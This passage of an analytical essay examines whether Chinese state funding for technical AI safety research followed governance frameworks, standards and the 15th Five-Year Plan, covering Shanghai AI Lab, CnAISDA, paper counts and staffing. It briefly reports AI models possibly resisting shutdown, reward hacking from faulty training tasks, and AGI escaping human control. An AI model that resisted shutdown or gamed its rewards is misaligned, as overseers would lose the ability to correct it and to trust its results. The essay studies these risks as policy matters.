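*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央视新闻, 2026), state television's account of the governance measures, describes better testing, identification of AI content, traceability, and emergency procedures inside companies. The government is to improve rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These tests have to be developed, so Wang was calling for technical work, but mostly for security engineering. Wang did not mention tests for deception or resistance to shutdown.

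### Previews of standards, or a list of worries?

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks could preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. They compare 2.0 with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States. They also judge that 2.0's main audience is domestic. The drafters released it at China's own Cybersecurity Week, and the following week Chinese diplomats took a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy, to the United Nations. However, the drafters also published an English translation and tied 1.0 to Xi's global initiative, which suggests a diplomatic aim as well.

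The wording of 3.0 partly supports this reading. Its fifth principle repeats, almost character for character, the lines on monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control in Xi's July 2026 speech, as Xinhua quoted them. TC260 evidently wanted its text to match Xi's. But those lines concern supervision, so they give the passages on research no extra authority.

A risk's inclusion in the framework is also weak evidence that it is a priority. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer consider it an open question how the Party ranks them. They expect control of political content to remain the top priority. TC260 listed foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent risks in both versions 1.0 and 3.0, and in 3.0 it called innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

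One major state-affiliated think tank did rank the risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. It accepted that AGI might escape human control, but made this a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank was probably CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, which had earlier narrowed its safety benchmark to hallucination. The preface to CAICT's January 2026 safety governance report has a similar emphasis. It presents safety as something to build into the "flywheel" of AI adoption so that industry can grow sustainably, and offers companies a practical framework for doing so.

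The ranking is better evidence about budgets than the framework is, because an adviser who ranks risks has to say which can wait, while TC260 could add loss of control to its list without giving any other risk lower priority. A ministry that followed this advice would fund work on present-day failures first. But the ranking rests on a forecast, and it predates the July 2026 incident and the box in 3.0. If officials now believe that models already resist shutdown, the reason for ranking loss of control low is weaker.

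### The standards that followed

TC260 quickly began turning the frameworks into standards. In January 2025, four months after 1.0, it released a draft AI Safety Standards System, which set out the existing and future standards needed to carry out the framework. According to Sheehan and Singer, some of these standards, those on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October. Labels help people recognise synthetic text and images and help the state trace them, but they don't help operators control a model.

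Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading AI applications. This standard could matter more for technical safety research than the grading scheme in 2.0, which did not require tests for dangerous capabilities or deception. If the standard required such tests for applications with a high grade, developers would have to pay for better ones. Sheehan and Singer found the 2.0 scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and sector regulators were expected to adapt it to their own fields.

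On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, adds that developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, while transition periods and sandboxes would ease the burden on companies. The commission has far more influence over public spending than TC260 does, but the measures in the report are legal and administrative, and none provides money for safety research.

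## Has money for technical safety research followed?

Chinese groups published nearly four times as many papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026 as in an average month two years earlier. One of the most productive groups, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is state-backed, so public money must support some of this work, but the amount is unknown. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes a lack of figures for targeted funding. Officials' plans for 2026 deal much more with controlling AI risks than with funding research on them.

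### Grants and the 2026 plans

The most likely sources of grants are the National Natural Science Foundation of China and MOST. Neither agency's total spending on alignment, interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities is public. As a rough guide to scale, the *anquan* task in MOST's 2020 round would have received about 25 million yuan if the ministry split that round's money equally.

Without a total, we cannot tell whether spending on technical safety research is substantial or very small. A professor can study alignment with a general machine-learning grant, and money labelled *anquan* can go to other work, because the word means both "safety" and "security."

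The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government published in March 2026, was a chance to turn the signals of the previous three years into instructions for funders. It covers 2026 to 2030 and mentions AI 30 times. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the safety content as mainly stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. The risk management includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in wording close to Xi's from April 2025. The only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

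The plan is more specific about research to make AI more capable, listing efficient training methods, systems that handle several kinds of data, agents and swarm intelligence. It also calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". The safety provisions mostly describe work for regulators rather than research topics. The previous plan, for 2021 to 2025, at least briefly mentioned "accelerating AI safety technology innovation". None of the safety provisions that Concordia AI reports from the new plan includes a sum for research.

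The wording of the annual report from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, changed in a similar way. In 2025 the commission wrote of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications", and in 2026 it called for faster construction of "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". The new phrase is slightly more specific, as Concordia AI notes, but it no longer mentions R&D.

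Ministers' press conferences that month did not fill the gap. The industry minister singled out safety and said that AI must remain under people's control. Yin Hejun, the science minister, briefly listed AI among the frontier technologies that need stronger research. Delegates to the annual political meetings were more worried. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control. He and the founder of another security company proposed using AI in cyber defence, which would bring more business to companies like theirs but would not show how to prevent a model from escaping control.

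### Shanghai AI Lab and other state-backed institutes

The best evidence that China has put resources into frontier safety comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that can assign staff to a subject without a public call for proposals. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how to monitor and manage the risks of the most capable models. They also published an analysis of the risks that various Chinese and foreign models pose.

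AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls this a significant step forward. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception by AI systems or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The lab used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI safety institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the lab's methods converging with British and American ones. The work is technical safety research even on a narrow definition, and it takes staff and computing power, but the lab's spending on it is not public. It also came out only three months after the Politburo's study session, so the lab probably started it before Xi spoke.

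Two other institutions test models for dangerous capabilities: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, and CAICT, the industry ministry's institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Chinese institutions test for a wide range of things. Some tests look for output that officials consider harmful to China's image, while others check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Even if these institutes published a budget for "safety evaluation", it would combine spending on content security with spending on frontier risk.

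BAAI also faces trade restrictions that more money from Beijing would not remove. In March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing allows non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage that too.

### CnAISDA's missing budget

Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA, launched in Paris in February 2025, as a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. After the Third Plenum called for an AI *anquan* supervision system in 2024, many observers had instead expected a Chinese safety institute that would test frontier models. CnAISDA's Chinese name uses the word for "network" rather than "association", and its members, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT, keep their separate identities.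 Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

The distinguished people involved in CnAISDA include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. But in October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official of the planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, so the backing was political rather than financial.

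In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. The institute, which is part of the government, tests models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities and studies "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. CnAISDA has no comparable programme. Its network structure does not explain the difference, because governments can fund networks, and Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations.

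Singer and colleagues offer two reasons why China chose a coalition. It spares the government from picking a winner among rival institutions, and the leadership probably supports it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry, fits this account particularly well. It has little connection with AI but coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be a member to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the safety specialists.

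At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held well-attended panels on global governance, the risks of AI agents and technical verification. Chinese companies also renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the first version in December 2024. The new version put slightly more weight on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Keeping such promises could lead companies to spend more on safety, but AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed similar international commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

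Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA's real influence to come through its members, who gain political standing from belonging to it. If that standing helped members such as Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab win larger budgets, the money would not pass through CnAISDA's accounts.

### Paper counts and what drives them

Concordia AI has tracked Chinese safety papers for longer than anyone else has tried to track the funding. Its May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. The papers covered topics including making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, and tests for "power-seeking". EconoTimes reports Concordia AI's next figures as around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. By then Concordia AI listed 28 key groups, 20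 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

The first figure is a six-month average, while the later two are for single months, which a conference deadline can easily inflate. The comparison also depends on Concordia AI having used the same definition of frontier safety throughout, even though the field's boundaries moved a good deal in those two years. These problems can't fully explain a fourfold rise, but they make the exact multiple unreliable.

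It is much harder to credit the rise to policy. Chinese groups were already publishing nearly 15 papers a month before the Third Plenum met in July 2024. The June 2025 count came only about two months after the Politburo's study session, too soon for any resulting grants to have produced those papers. Such grants could have contributed to the April 2026 count, but only if a funder moved much faster than MOST did after 2017.

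Other developments could explain the growth even if the Politburo had said nothing about AI safety. Chinese developers released strong models that anyone could download, so university groups could study them without training their own. Foreign laboratories were publishing methods that others could copy, as Shanghai AI Lab did with Inspect. Young researchers also follow subjects that conferences reward.

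A paper's funding acknowledgements identify the agency that paid for the work, and a grant number can lead back to the original call for proposals. But the team may have won the grant years earlier for a broader subject.

Showing that a recent signal caused the funding would require a call for proposals that cites the signal and names a frontier safety topic, and papers that acknowledge grants from that call.

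### Hidden in general budgets, or thin?

Safety research may receive more state money than the records show, because 20 of the 28 key groups are at universities, where ordinary budgets pay for salaries, students and much of the equipment. A professor who moves from image recognition to interpretability keeps that support, and no document mentions a safety programme. The same is true when a state laboratory reassigns a team. The state may therefore have funded the growth in safety papers without deciding to do so.

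That is probably true, but it means the support depends on the interests of individual professors and laboratory directors, who can quietly drop the subject. A general budget is also less useful for expensive work, such as testing the largest models or retraining them to see whether a safeguard holds, and it does not help people outside the established institutions.

Evidence from the companies suggests that funding is thin. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society, 2026), based on a visit to the World AI Conference, concluded that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. Chips are part of the reason. The laboratories still want more advanced ones, and their engineers spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware. Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power can therefore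 undermine safety. These people have an interest in saying so, since Chinese companies want the restrictions lifted, but a laboratory short of chips does have to choose between safety research and other uses.

If companies' safety work is mostly compliance, the rules largely determine what they pay for. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and *AI Safety in China #26* says this could speed up national standards.

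CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. The two run a Chinese AI safety community whose courses attract laboratory employees. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a model learns to collect the reward for a task without doing what the task was meant to teach. Chinese laboratories buy many of their training tasks from outside vendors, and faulty tasks teach models to cheat. In one set that Xiaomi released, two thirds of the tasks leaked information through the code's change history.

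According to CMLKevin and Sun, project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities, and companies think it too costly to slow development for repairs. Their staffing figure of five or ten people is a guess by people seeking donations, and it leaves out the larger teams that handle content rules. Even so, the figure would have to be far too low for there to be a serious research department. There are some signs of change. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

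Test results point the same way, though less clearly. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lead on both capability and safety in a Concordia AI monitor of 47 frontier models. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI found Chinese models the easiest to jailbreak. But most of the reported gap between American and Chinese developers disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded. Weak safeguards are common among developers everywhere outside those two companies, so they are poor evidence of anything specific to Chinese funding.

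Independent researchers are worst off. Nick Corvino argued in a ChinaTalk essay of 5 October 2026 that they have "basically no money". According to EconoTimes's summary of the essay, his reasons are that philanthropy is limited, full-time posts are few, and companies that sell safety services need customers willing to pay. He also thinks that the rules for non-profit work favour established institutions. This is consistent with Concordia AI's counts, since twenty universities can publish more papers even if researchers outside them cannot find paid work.

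Philanthropy in China is large, but donation totals reveal little about funding for AI safety. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data estimated that social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, about three quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan. Even a thousandth of that would be more than half the funding for MOST's *anquan* task under the equal-split estimate, so the research total is too broad to show whether safety researchers received a useful amount or nothing.

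Foreign foundations, which pay for much independent safety research in the United States and Britain, cannot easily make up the difference. Under the Overseas NGO Law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account has to receive the money. Chinese social organisations must also seek approval for foreign donations, according to ICNL, which studies non-profit law, and officials have wide discretion to refuse registration. Small informal research groups usually lack the administrative staff that university laboratories have to deal with these rules.

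### A minimum share for safety

In a 2024 article in *Science*, two of CnAISDA's leaders, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists in urging large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Both men were advising on AI policy when the 15th Five-Year Plan was written, but the provisions that Concordia AI describes in the plan include no minimum share for safety.

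A third would be a drastic change. A third of MOST's 2020 round of 560 million yuan would have been about 187 million, more than seven times the equal-split estimate for the *anquan* task. Even a much smaller share would force agencies to publish a figure, which no one has now. But the agencies would first have to define what counts as *anquan*. If content filters and network security qualified, a ministry might be able to meet the target without funding any new work on alignment or loss of control.
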